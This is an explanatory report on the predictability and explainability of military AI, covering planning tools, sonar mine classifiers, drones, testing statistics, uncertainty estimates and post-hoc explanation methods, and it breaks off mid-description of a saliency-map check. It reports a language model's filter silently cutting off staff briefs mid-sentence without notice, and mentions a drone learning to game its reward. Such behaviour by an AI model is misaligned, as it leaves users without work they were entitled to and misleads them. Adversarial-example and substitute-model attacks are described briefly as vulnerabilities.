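# Explainability and predictability requirements for military AI in decision support, threat detection, unmanned vehicles and training

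## Military AI and why its behaviour is hard to foresee or explain

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as sorting sensor images, drafting plans or steering vehicles. The label covers very different programs. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one kind of military system often do not apply to another, and that people debating the subject should name the system they mean.

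Governments, armed forces and humanitarian bodies almost everywhere want military AI to be predictable and explainable. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools applied to it, to give people understandable reasons for its outputs. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, combines the two in the requirement that AI should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand. Both properties are harder to achieve than they sound, partly because of how engineers now build AI and partly because of the conditions of war.

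### Four uses

In September 2025 American, Canadian and British operators at a US Air Force battle laboratory in Las Vegas tested software that drafts courses of action, which are sequences of moves that fit a commander's intent, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reported that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) cautions that the vendor of the best tool had cleaned and organised the data beforehand and that the trial lasted only two weeks. Such software is a type of decision support system, which analyses information and offers assessments or options to a human who decides. In August 2026 NATO announced that another such system,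 its Maven Smart System, had reached full operational capability (Military Strategy Magazine, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, 2026).

The second use is threat detection, such as in mine-hunting. An autonomous underwater vehicle surveys the seabed with sonar and brings back far more images than a crew can comfortably inspect. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, flags the images that may show a mine. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, an early survey by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes a trial in which researchers laid dummy mines, rocks and other objects on the seabed. A neural network (explained below) found more of the mine shapes and raised fewer false alarms than a traditional classifier.

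Unmanned vehicles are already numerous. NATO (2026) counted 300 unmanned systems at REPMUS, an exercise that Portugal hosted in August and September 2026 with representatives of 36 navies. One of the nine cases in EDA's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) is a drone that steers itself clear of other aircraft. (EDA is the European Defence Agency, an EU body.)

The same annex covers training, where AI can play the enemy. A fighter pilot in a simulator, for example, might face an aircraft controlled by software. Soldiers, vehicles and aircraft controlled this way are called computer-generated forces. A foolish move by the software opponent causes no immediate harm, but it may teach the trainee something false about real opponents.

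### Written rules and learned behaviour

The oldest way to build any of these systems is to write down rules. Decision support systems date from the 1970s, as Wood and colleagues note, and the early ones relied on decision trees, which are branching series of questions with a recommendation at the end of each branch. A simulated pilot might have the rule "if an opponent is behind you and within two kilometres, turn hard left". Anyone who reads the rule knows what the aircraft will do and why. But a few thousand interacting rules can be too many for anyone to follow. Svenmarck and colleagues warned that when a learning algorithm generates a decision tree, the result may be almost impossible for people to interpret, even on a toy problem.

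In machine learning, engineers supply examples in place of rules, and a procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, write a sonar classifier as y = f_θ(x). Here x is the image, y is the label ("target" or "not a target"), and θ stands for the adjustable numbers, or parameters, inside the program. Training repeats one small step:

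θ ← θ − λ ∇_θ L(f_θ(x), y)

The loss, L, measures how wrong the current output is. The gradient, ∇_θ L, gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would increase the loss, so the step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. λ sets the size of the step. After many passes through the images, the outputs mostly match the labels, although no one has written a rule about what a mine looks like.

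The function f is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. These weights are the network's parameters. The arithmetic of any one unit is easy to check, but the number of parameters makes the whole network difficult to follow. The networks that Moore and colleagues tested had from under one million to 303 million parameters.

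A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters. The surrounding code mostly multiplies and adds, and would look much the same if the network sorted photographs of dogs. An engineer can inspect every parameter and still have no idea how the network will treat the next image. This is the black box problem. *Managing Expectations*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, defines the black box as processing that human operators can neither explain nor understand. The network is just as opaque to the people who built it, so secrecy has little to do with the problem.

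Engineers therefore find out what a network does mainly by running it. Moore and colleagues had sonar images from three places; they trained each network on two of them and tested it on the third, in rotation. Every network learned to sort its training images almost perfectly. On the unfamiliar seabed, average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards a network for ranking real targets above clutter) ranged from 55 to nearly 90. Two networks of the same size, 28 million parameters, scored 57 and 73. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the code or the training results. Networks are also known to sometimes learn coincidences in their training data. If most targets happened to lie on sand, a sandy background might itself make a network more likely to report a target. Surprisingly, networks first trained on ordinary photographs did better than those first trained on radar or ultrasound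 images, which look more like sonar.

Reinforcement learning does not use labelled examples. Designers set a reward, such as points for reaching a destination and a large penalty for a collision, and the software tries out manoeuvres in a simulator and adjusts its parameters to favour those that earn more. The self-steering drone in the EDA annex is trained this way, and it learns some manoeuvres that no designer thought of. According to the annex, the simulated situations may not represent real ones well, and the operator may not see the drone's whole path in advance. The operator therefore has to watch the performance readings during the manoeuvre to judge whether the drone will avoid the collision.

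Language models, the technology behind chatbots and many new staff tools, are very large neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. Their input can be anything that someone can write down, so testers can try only a small fraction of the possibilities. A bad answer may also look fine. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models ten invented crises, each in a packet of ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it starts planning. The best model met 62% of the 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that experts had drawn up, though there is no human score for comparison. About six in ten of the failures were omissions, which leave a commander with no wrong sentence to query. On two of the crises, the content filter of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off nine out of ten briefs in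 mid-sentence without any notice of refusal, and a staff that had tried the model only on the other eight crises would have had no warning of this.

### What war adds

Civilian AI works the same way internally, and its errors can also kill, as in a hospital or an aircraft. Defence is harder than most civilian settings because several difficulties occur together.

Suitable training data are scarce. Armed forces record a great deal, but Svenmarck and colleagues pointed out that they do so for debriefing and reconstruction, and that the recordings may not suit machine learning. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that classifies mines in sonar images. The first stage of its training used 1,170 sonar images, while the general-purpose image model it was compared with had used 1.7 billion images. The sonar system still did better, which suggests that relevant data can largely make up for a smaller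 dataset. However, no such data exist for a new type of mine that nobody has recorded yet.

Tests show how a military AI system behaves in the conditions the testers chose, but an enemy will look for other conditions that make it fail. Svenmarck and colleagues got a network to label a minivan as a Siberian husky by changing the photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An attacker does not need a copy of the network to do this. They can send it inputs, train a substitute on its answers, and use the substitute to work out how to deceive the original. The same survey raised the possibility that a camouflage pattern on the ground could fool a drone's object detector, and it found no complete defence against such attacks.

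Some military AI also works so fast that an explanation taking five minutes to read is of little use. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial at the Las Vegas laboratory, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 targeting problems in an hour. That is more than one a second, too fast for anyone to examine the reasons for each. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves the selection of targets to human judgement, according to Richards and Arrington.

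Finally, an error may kill people the law protects. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks first whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

### The people around the machine

Armed forces often answer these worries by saying that a human stays in charge, but how much that helps depends on the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. EDA's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) says that people still make most military decisions, naming the Israeli missile defence system Iron Dome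 and the close-range defences of ships as exceptions. It predicts that autonomy will increase.

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if they would sometimes reject the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) describe it as deference replacing judgement. Distrusting the system in general does not solve the problem, because a commander who ignores a correct warning can also lose ships. Armed forces want calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

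Growing trust in an AI tool does not show that the trust is calibrated. Henley reported that operators came to the planning trial sceptical and grew to trust the tools. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point. That approach sounds sensible, but judging whether the operators' trust was calibrated would require knowing how often they caught the bad plans.

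### Who needs to know what

The EDA white paper lists more than a dozen roles involved with a military AI system, from developers and evaluators to auditors, operators and courts. Six kinds of people matter most for predictability and explainability, and their needs differ.

| Person | What they need to foresee | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How a change in data or design will alter the system's behaviour | Why it fails, in enough technical detail to repair it |
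| Tester | Whether results from trials will hold in the field | Which conditions the trials left out, and whether right answers came about for wrong reasons |
| Operator | What the system will do in the next seconds or minutes | What it has detected, how certain the result is, and when to take over |
| Commander | What will follow from using it in this place, at this time | Its limits, and the grounds for a recommendation that he or she must answer for |
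| Investigator | Whether the same thing could happen again | Which data, design choices and people led to the outcome |
| Trainee | How real opponents tend to behave, though not every move of the simulated one | Why the simulated opponent acted as it did, and whether a real one would |

Information that helps one of these people can be useless to another. The Department of War reported that, in one case in the earlier Las Vegas trial, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That finding is useful to a developer, but an operator using the tool without that change needed to know which three in ten recommendations to reject.

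A system can meet the requirement for predictability or explainability without meeting the other. Suppose a navy runs a neural network over sonar images of the same harbour every week for two years, and each time it flags about 95 of every 100 dummy mines. The crew can predict next week's result quite well, though nobody can say what in an image triggers a flag. Now suppose a small unmanned boat follows one written rule, which is to turn away from whichever vessel is nearest. Anyone can explain each turn afterwards, but nobody can predict where the boat will be in ten minutes in a busy strait, because that depends on what all the other vessels do.

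## Predictability and how it can be measured

An unmanned boat's next turn can be predictable from the positions of other vessels even when its location in ten minutes is not. People who ask for predictable military AI may therefore mean different things, and Holland Michel distinguished three of these meanings.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. It is high for a classifier that found 95% of dummy mines in trials and finds 94% of real mines at sea. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate a deployed system's individual actions in surroundings they only partly know. It is low for an unmanned boat in a busy strait. Predictability of effects is how well people can anticipate the consequences of using a system, such as what a weapon will destroy and who nearby could be harmed.

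Technical predictability is the easiest to measure, since testers can subtract one score from another. To measure operational predictability, testers can pause an exercise at intervals, have operators write down what the vehicle will do next, and count how often the operators are right. The predictability of effects is harder to measure, because the worst effects are rare and a commander may use a given weapon only a few times. All these figures depend on who is predicting, and where. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the UN disarmament institute's research, concludes that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, partly because people differ in their capacity to understand a system. How well a drone's engineers predict its behaviour would be a poor guide to how well a newly trained crew could predict it.

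### Reliability and determinism

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions, and a system can be reliable without being predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) illustrates this with the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine detonates every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is well understood. But its effects are highly unpredictable because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. Conversely, a classifier that misses 40% of naval mines both in trials and at sea is unreliable but predictable in the technical sense, so a navy could plan for the misses.

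A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Most neural networks are deterministic once training has fixed their parameters, although language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. Determinism makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't show how the program will respond to an untested input. Predictability doesn't always require determinism. For example, six thousand rolls of a die should produce roughly a thousand sixes, even though nobody can foresee the result of each roll.

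### The drone in the tunnels

Holland Michel imagined a fully autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone is exceptionally reliable and performs just as it did in tests, but its operators cannot know what it will encounter underground, so they cannot know exactly what it will do. He concluded that every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some degree, because designers build such systems to cope with situations that operators cannot anticipate.

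In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) accepted the example but denied that it shows a problem. He argued that soldiers on the same mission would be at least as hard to predict, as would a simple program with one fixed output for each input. In his view, what matters is whether people can predict what the system will do given a particular input.

The drone's action can be written as a = f(x), where x is what its sensors pick up and f is what its software does with that input. Before launch, the operators may be ignorant of x, f, or both. In Holland Michel's tunnel case, they don't know x. Wood replies that not knowing x is normal in war, and that a predictability requirement should be about f.

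The reply works against a demand to know every move in advance, which would rule out sending people as well as drones. The landmine is a hard case for it, though. A landmine's f is very simple, but states still agreed to ban the weapon in 1997 because ignorance of x had killed or maimed so many civilians. Wood's position partly covers this case, because he wants combatants to be able to predict how a weapon will function in the contexts where they plan to use it, and that takes some knowledge of the context. The ICRC would restrict x directly, by limiting the system's task, the area it covers and the time it runs. Engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the sky holds fewer surprises than a city street.

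Knowing f is also harder than it sounds when f is a neural network. Wood grants that training cannot cover every scenario from every angle and in all weathers, so a network will almost always have some capacity to surprise its users. An operator might also predict that the drone will turn back at a blocked junction, but the network receives only an array of numbers from a camera or laser scanner, and a person would call millions of different arrays "a blocked junction". The prediction is useful only if the network treats nearly all of them alike. The minivan that became a husky shows that it may not, and according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), there is typically no formal theory to rule such jumps out. Wood's question should therefore be widened to whether people can predict what the system will do across all the inputs they would describe in the same way.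 They usually can with a short written rule, but with a network they have to test to find out whether they can.

### Systems that keep learning

If a drone keeps adjusting its parameters during a mission, the function f changes as well as its input x, so earlier tests describe a program that has since changed. Wood sets such systems aside in a footnote, saying that learning in the field can lead to much deeper kinds of unpredictability. He credits that objection to Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo.

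Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, use the term "predictability problem" to mean that people deploying an AI system cannot foresee everything it will do. Their definition covers correct outputs as well as errors. A system may do exactly what its objective rewards and still produce a result that nobody foresaw or wanted. For example, a patrol drone rewarded for each hour of unbroken surveillance might learn to stay over whichever valley is easiest to watch.

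The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* observes that predicting what a learning machine will do requires knowing what it has learned since it left its designers. In war, it may be impossible to find this out even afterwards. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that if a system can rewrite its own program in operation, nobody can later be certain what code was running. A log of every change would help, provided the machine is recovered.

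Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues note in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the hardware and software of such a system limit what it can do, so a drone without a weapon cannot learn to shoot. They regard predictability as a spectrum, and think that even a highly unpredictable component might be acceptable if it can do very little harm.

Armed forces can also freeze the parameters before deployment, do all further learning at base and test again before the next mission. However, a frozen system cannot adapt when the enemy does. Wood and Rebera say that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace a version before anyone has fully reviewed it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, add that a model ready for use at deployment can become unready later. An earlier study, the *Summer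 Study on Autonomy*, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts."

### When conditions change

Even a network whose weights are fixed can do much worse in the field than in tests. Suppose a target classifier is right 98% of the time in clear air and 60% in smoke. Its testers run 90% of their trials in clear air, but the battlefield is smoky more than half the time.

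| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test trials | Share of field use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 98% | 90% | 40% |
| Smoke | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **94.2%** | **75.2%** |

The classifier's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy in clear air (98%) and in smoke (60%): 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2% in testing, and 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 60 = 75.2% in the field. The overall figure falls only because there is more smoke in the field. If the testers report only the 94.2%, the commander will expect 19 points more than the system delivers. If they report the two accuracies separately, anyone with a fair idea of how much smoke to expect can work out the 75.2%. An enemy with smoke generators can control how much smoke there is, so a cautious commander would plan on 60%.

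Separate figures for each condition don't help with conditions that nobody tested. Browne and Bailey mention a vision system that is trained mostly on desert terrain and then has to work in jungle. A table like the one above would have no row for jungle. They mainly criticize the technology readiness scale, which the US Department of Defense uses to rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. An AI system can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because a single field demonstration may not expose the weakness. They propose five further criteria. One is "justified confidence", which requires evidence from a range of conditions, including attempts to break the system, and a decision about whether the remaining errors are tolerable for the mission. A 5% error rate might be acceptable in software that makes recommendations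 but not in software that controls a lethal weapon.

### What a clean test record proves

The number of trials needed for justified confidence is larger than most people would guess. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n clean trials can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. That leaves

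p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test campaigns would finish without a failure. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than four years at twenty sorties a day. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a classifier that examined a thousand objects a day would make a mistake every ten days on average.

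The bound holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled, in the proportions in which they sampled them. Three hundred trials without a failure in clear air don't show how the system will perform in smoke. The bound also depends on the trials being independent, which is easy to get wrong. If testers run a deterministic program 300 times on the same recording, they get the same result each time and learn no more than they would from one run.

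The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If each of a hundred drones has a 1% chance of failing on a mission, and the failures are independent, the commander should expect to lose about one drone per mission and will almost never lose them all. If every failure instead comes from the same flaw in their shared software, all hundred drones will fail together on about one mission in 100, and none will fail on the others. Trials of one drone at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

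Simulation is the obvious way to run large numbers of trials, and Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. The ICRC is more doubtful, because engineers can build an accurate simulation only if they know all the critical scenarios and how to recreate them faithfully, and the simulation itself then needs testing. The ICRC adds that testers cannot know what percentage of a system's possible outputs they have seen.

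American testers assume that such gaps will remain. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that black-box components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios." It recommends testing throughout a system's life, including after the armed forces have accepted it, and monitors that check the system while it runs. It also recommends adversarial testing and automated searches for the boundaries at which behaviour changes. These searches should find more faults per trial than random sampling, but the 3/n formula does not apply to them because trials chosen to cause failures are not a representative sample of ordinary use. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover planning software like the tools in the Las Vegas trial.

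Testers also need a requirement specific enough that a system could fail it. In a report on US military AI testing, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, urged policy offices to work with engineers to turn broad principles into performance parameters that testers can assess. Because no test could settle whether a system is "predictable", a testable requirement might instead specify at least 90% accuracy in each of six listed conditions, at 95% confidence.

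Some failures will get past any test. UNIDIR (2021) calls these inevitable but unforeseeable failures "known unknowns". A commander can be confident that a large fleet of drones will have some of them without knowing what they will be.

### Estimates of uncertainty

Test results describe a system's average performance, but an operator looking at a sonar image needs to know how far to trust that particular output. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, including people's behaviour. For example, more training data may not settle whether two opposing aircraft will each turn left or right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which further effort could in principle remedy. If a mine is of a type missing from the network's training data, more data would help a great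 deal.

Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output. The ICRC asked what it means for reliability when a car's software labels an object "89% stop sign". If the scores are calibrated, about 89 of every 100 objects with that score are stop signs. Networks often give scores that are too high, and engineers correct this by rescaling them against labelled examples that the network did not train on.

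Calibration is an average over examples like those the engineers used, and it can fail when the examples change. Suppose the classifier in the smoke gave every output a score of 94.2%. It would be perfectly calibrated on the test mix but badly overconfident in the field. If it instead gave 98% in clear air and 60% in smoke, its scores would be right on both mixes, and the operator could tell which outputs to double-check. In thick fog, which was in none of the examples, the scores might be meaningless.

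Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. A common design measures how far a new image lies from the training images, often by comparing the activity they produce inside the network, and raises a flag beyond a set distance. Engineers can set that distance so that only 5% of familiar images raise a flag, but they cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch, because they have no representative sample of them to test it on. A new mine that looked like an ordinary rock could pass without a flag, as could a decoy that an enemy had designed to look familiar. The 5% figure is also no longer reliable if ordinary images change, for instance because the navy fits a new sonar.

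Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee in exchange for a vaguer answer. The system outputs a set of labels, such as "mine or rock", and the set contains the correct label at least as often as the engineers have specified, say 90% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each example, compute a strangeness score: 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the correct label.
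3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the users will tolerate. Call it q. With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, output every label whose strangeness score is no greater than q.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the strangeness score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no greater than q, in which case the set includes the correct label. This proof does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for a black box and even for a bad network, though a bad network will produce larger sets.

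The guarantee is still an average across conditions. The sets might contain the correct label 94% of the time in clear air and 54% of the time in smoke, which averages 90% on the test mix but 70% in the field, where smoke is more common. Engineers can fix this by repeating the procedure separately for clear air and for smoke, if they have labelled examples of both and the system can detect which condition it is in. They cannot do this for conditions that nobody foresaw. The guarantee also lapses when someone retrains the network without repeating the procedure, or when an enemy picks the inputs, because the new images no longer come from the same source as the old ones.

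### Predictable to whom?

An enemy also tries to predict what a system will do. The ICRC describes the anti-radar loitering weapon, which flies around until it detects a particular type of radar signal and then dives on the source. The user does not know which radar it will attack, when it will attack, or whether civilians will be nearby. The enemy knows where the radars are and which are switched on, so they may foresee the attack better than the person who launched the weapon. They could turn the radars off or use a cheap transmitter as a decoy.

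Designers thus have a reason to make a system's behaviour hard to foresee. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* alleges that they do this deliberately, to keep the weapons ahead of enemy systems. That is doubtful for weapons in service, at least in the period that the ICRC surveyed in 2019, when autonomous weapons generally ran on simple written rules. The attraction is clearer in air combat. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which Wood describes, AI pilots reliably outperformed human ones in several respects, and their software was almost certainly opaque. A manoeuvre that the opponent cannot foresee is an advantage, but it may cause a collision if a wingman cannot foresee it either. CNAS cautions that novel tactics from machine learning can improve performance but still hold back adoption if developers neglect the concerns of testers and operators.

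A system can be predictable to its own side and unpredictable to the enemy if the two have different information. Suppose a drone guards one of four gates each night. If it follows a regular rota, an enemy who has watched for a month can always choose an unguarded gate. If it picks a gate at random, the enemy has a one-in-four chance of meeting it, whichever gate they try. The garrison can draw up the random list in advance, so that it knows where the drone will be each night. Similarly, designers could fix where a system may go, what it may attack and when it must stop, and let it vary its behaviour within those limits.

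This works only while the information stays secret. An enemy who captures the list knows the drone's position as well as the garrison does. Capturing the drone itself could be worse, because if the enemy found an input that fooled it, that input would probably fool every other drone with the same software.

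## Explainability and whether explanations are accurate

Armed forces also ask for explainability, a term that overlaps with several others. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 articles and noted that researchers often use these terms interchangeably. Separating them is useful because a system can have one of these properties and lack the others.

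| Term | Meaning | Example for a mine classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The system, or a tool applied to it, can give people understandable reasons for its outputs | The crew learns that a round outline and its shadow triggered the alarm |
| Interpretability | People can follow the model's workings directly | The crew could apply the model's rules by hand |
| Transparency | People can inspect the code, data and parameters | An inspector can open a file of 28 million parameters |
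| Understandability | A particular person can grasp the information on offer | A sonar operator can follow the explanation without training in statistics |
| Traceability | Investigators can reconstruct which data, design choices and people led to an outcome | A log records the image, the software version and the officer who cleared the route |

Official definitions of explainability differ. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI put explainability and traceability under one heading, which requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The US Department of Defense adopted principles in 2020 that include traceability but not explainability. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used a broader definition. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an explainable system as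 one that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Conveying future behaviour is close to what other bodies call predictability, so a supplier could meet one body's requirement for explainable AI but not another's.

Academics also disagree about whether interpretability and explainability are the same. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats both as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, insists on the difference between explaining a black box and building a model that needs no separate explanation.

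### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow its workings directly. A warship's software might, for instance, use these rules to decide which radar contacts to flag:

1. If the contact sends no civilian identification code and flies faster than 400 knots, flag it.
2. Otherwise, if it is descending towards the ship, flag it.
3. Otherwise, do not flag it.

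A person could have written this list, but an algorithm can also learn one from data. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin describes, searches for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Without such a penalty, a learned model can become the kind of unreadable decision tree that Svenmarck and colleagues warned about.

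CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to find three rules that predicted whether someone would be arrested again, based only on age, sex and past offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used by American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. However, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. It is not a neural network, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match deep learning.

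A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's outputs afterwards, without changing the model. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), this lets developers keep whichever model performs best, but the explanation inherently differs from the way that model operates.

### How the main post-hoc methods work

**Heat maps**, also called saliency maps, colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but engineers hold the parameters fixed and calculate how much the score S for one label would change if they changed each pixel xᵢ slightly. Each pixel's brightness on the map is |∂S/∂xᵢ|.

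This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed. Svenmarck and colleagues noted that such a map may highlight the hidden part of a half-covered object, presumably because uncovering it would raise the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this problem by also accounting for which features are present.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of a single input:

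1. Take the image in question and make many altered copies, for example by greying out random patches.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores. Its coefficients estimate how much each patch raises or lowers the score.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, so it also works on a supplier's secret software. But the result depends on how the analyst alters the copies and on what counts as a close resemblance. The result is also easy to misread, because large coefficients for patches of sand show that the classifier is reacting to sand, not that sand has anything to do with mines. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises LIME and similar tools for blurring the distinction between correlation and causation.

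**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a program's output, they divide the rise in a score among the input features. Suppose a program gives a radar contact a threat score of 0.1 with no features, 0.5 with speed alone, 0.2 with heading alone and 0.9 with both. Speed adds 0.4 if it is included first and 0.7 if it is included after heading, so the method averages over every order and credits speed with 0.55.

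| Order | Speed adds | Heading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then heading | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Heading, then speed | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.25** |

The two averages sum to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the program has only the features in S. Twenty features form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

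On their own, speed adds 0.4 to the score and heading adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when the contact is both fast and inbound, and the method splits it equally between speed and heading. An operator who sees "speed 0.55, heading 0.25" cannot tell that the combination matters, and might expect the score to fall by 0.25 if the contact were not inbound, when it would actually fall by 0.4.

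Running a program with "no features" is also difficult, because most programs need a value for every input. Engineers usually fill in the missing values from past contacts, and their choice of contacts changes the answer.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Rudin's example is a bank telling an applicant that he would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. For the radar contact, software would search for the smallest change that brings the score below the alarm threshold, and might report that the contact would not have raised an alarm if it had been moving 80 knots slower. A turn of 15 degrees might also have prevented the alarm. To compare the two changes, an engineer has to decide how many knots count as equal to a degree. With images, the smallest change that turns a "minivan" into a "husky" may be invisible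 to people, so the explanation would be correct but useless.

### Testing for faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary. If a simpler model used to explain a black box agrees with it 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell when.

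This proves less than it seems to, because an explanation such as "The network ignored the top half of the image" can be entirely true while leaving out nearly everything about the network. Rudin's more serious point is that a stand-in can agree with the black box almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, but a defendant who relied on it would wrongly believe that the model had judged him by his race. Similarly, if nearly all the mines in a set of sonar images lay on sand, a stand-in could reproduce a network's answers from the type of seabed even though the network used the object's outline.

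A heat map indicates which part of a picture affected the network's score for a label, but not what the network did with that part. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, and a viewer who sees the dog highlighted will tend to supply the missing reason. Armed forces buying such a tool could easily ask to see the maps for a few wrong labels as well.

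*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a more systematic test, which scrambles the network's weights:

1. Make a heat map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Make the map again and measure how closely it resembles the original, for example by checking whether the same pixels are still the brightest.
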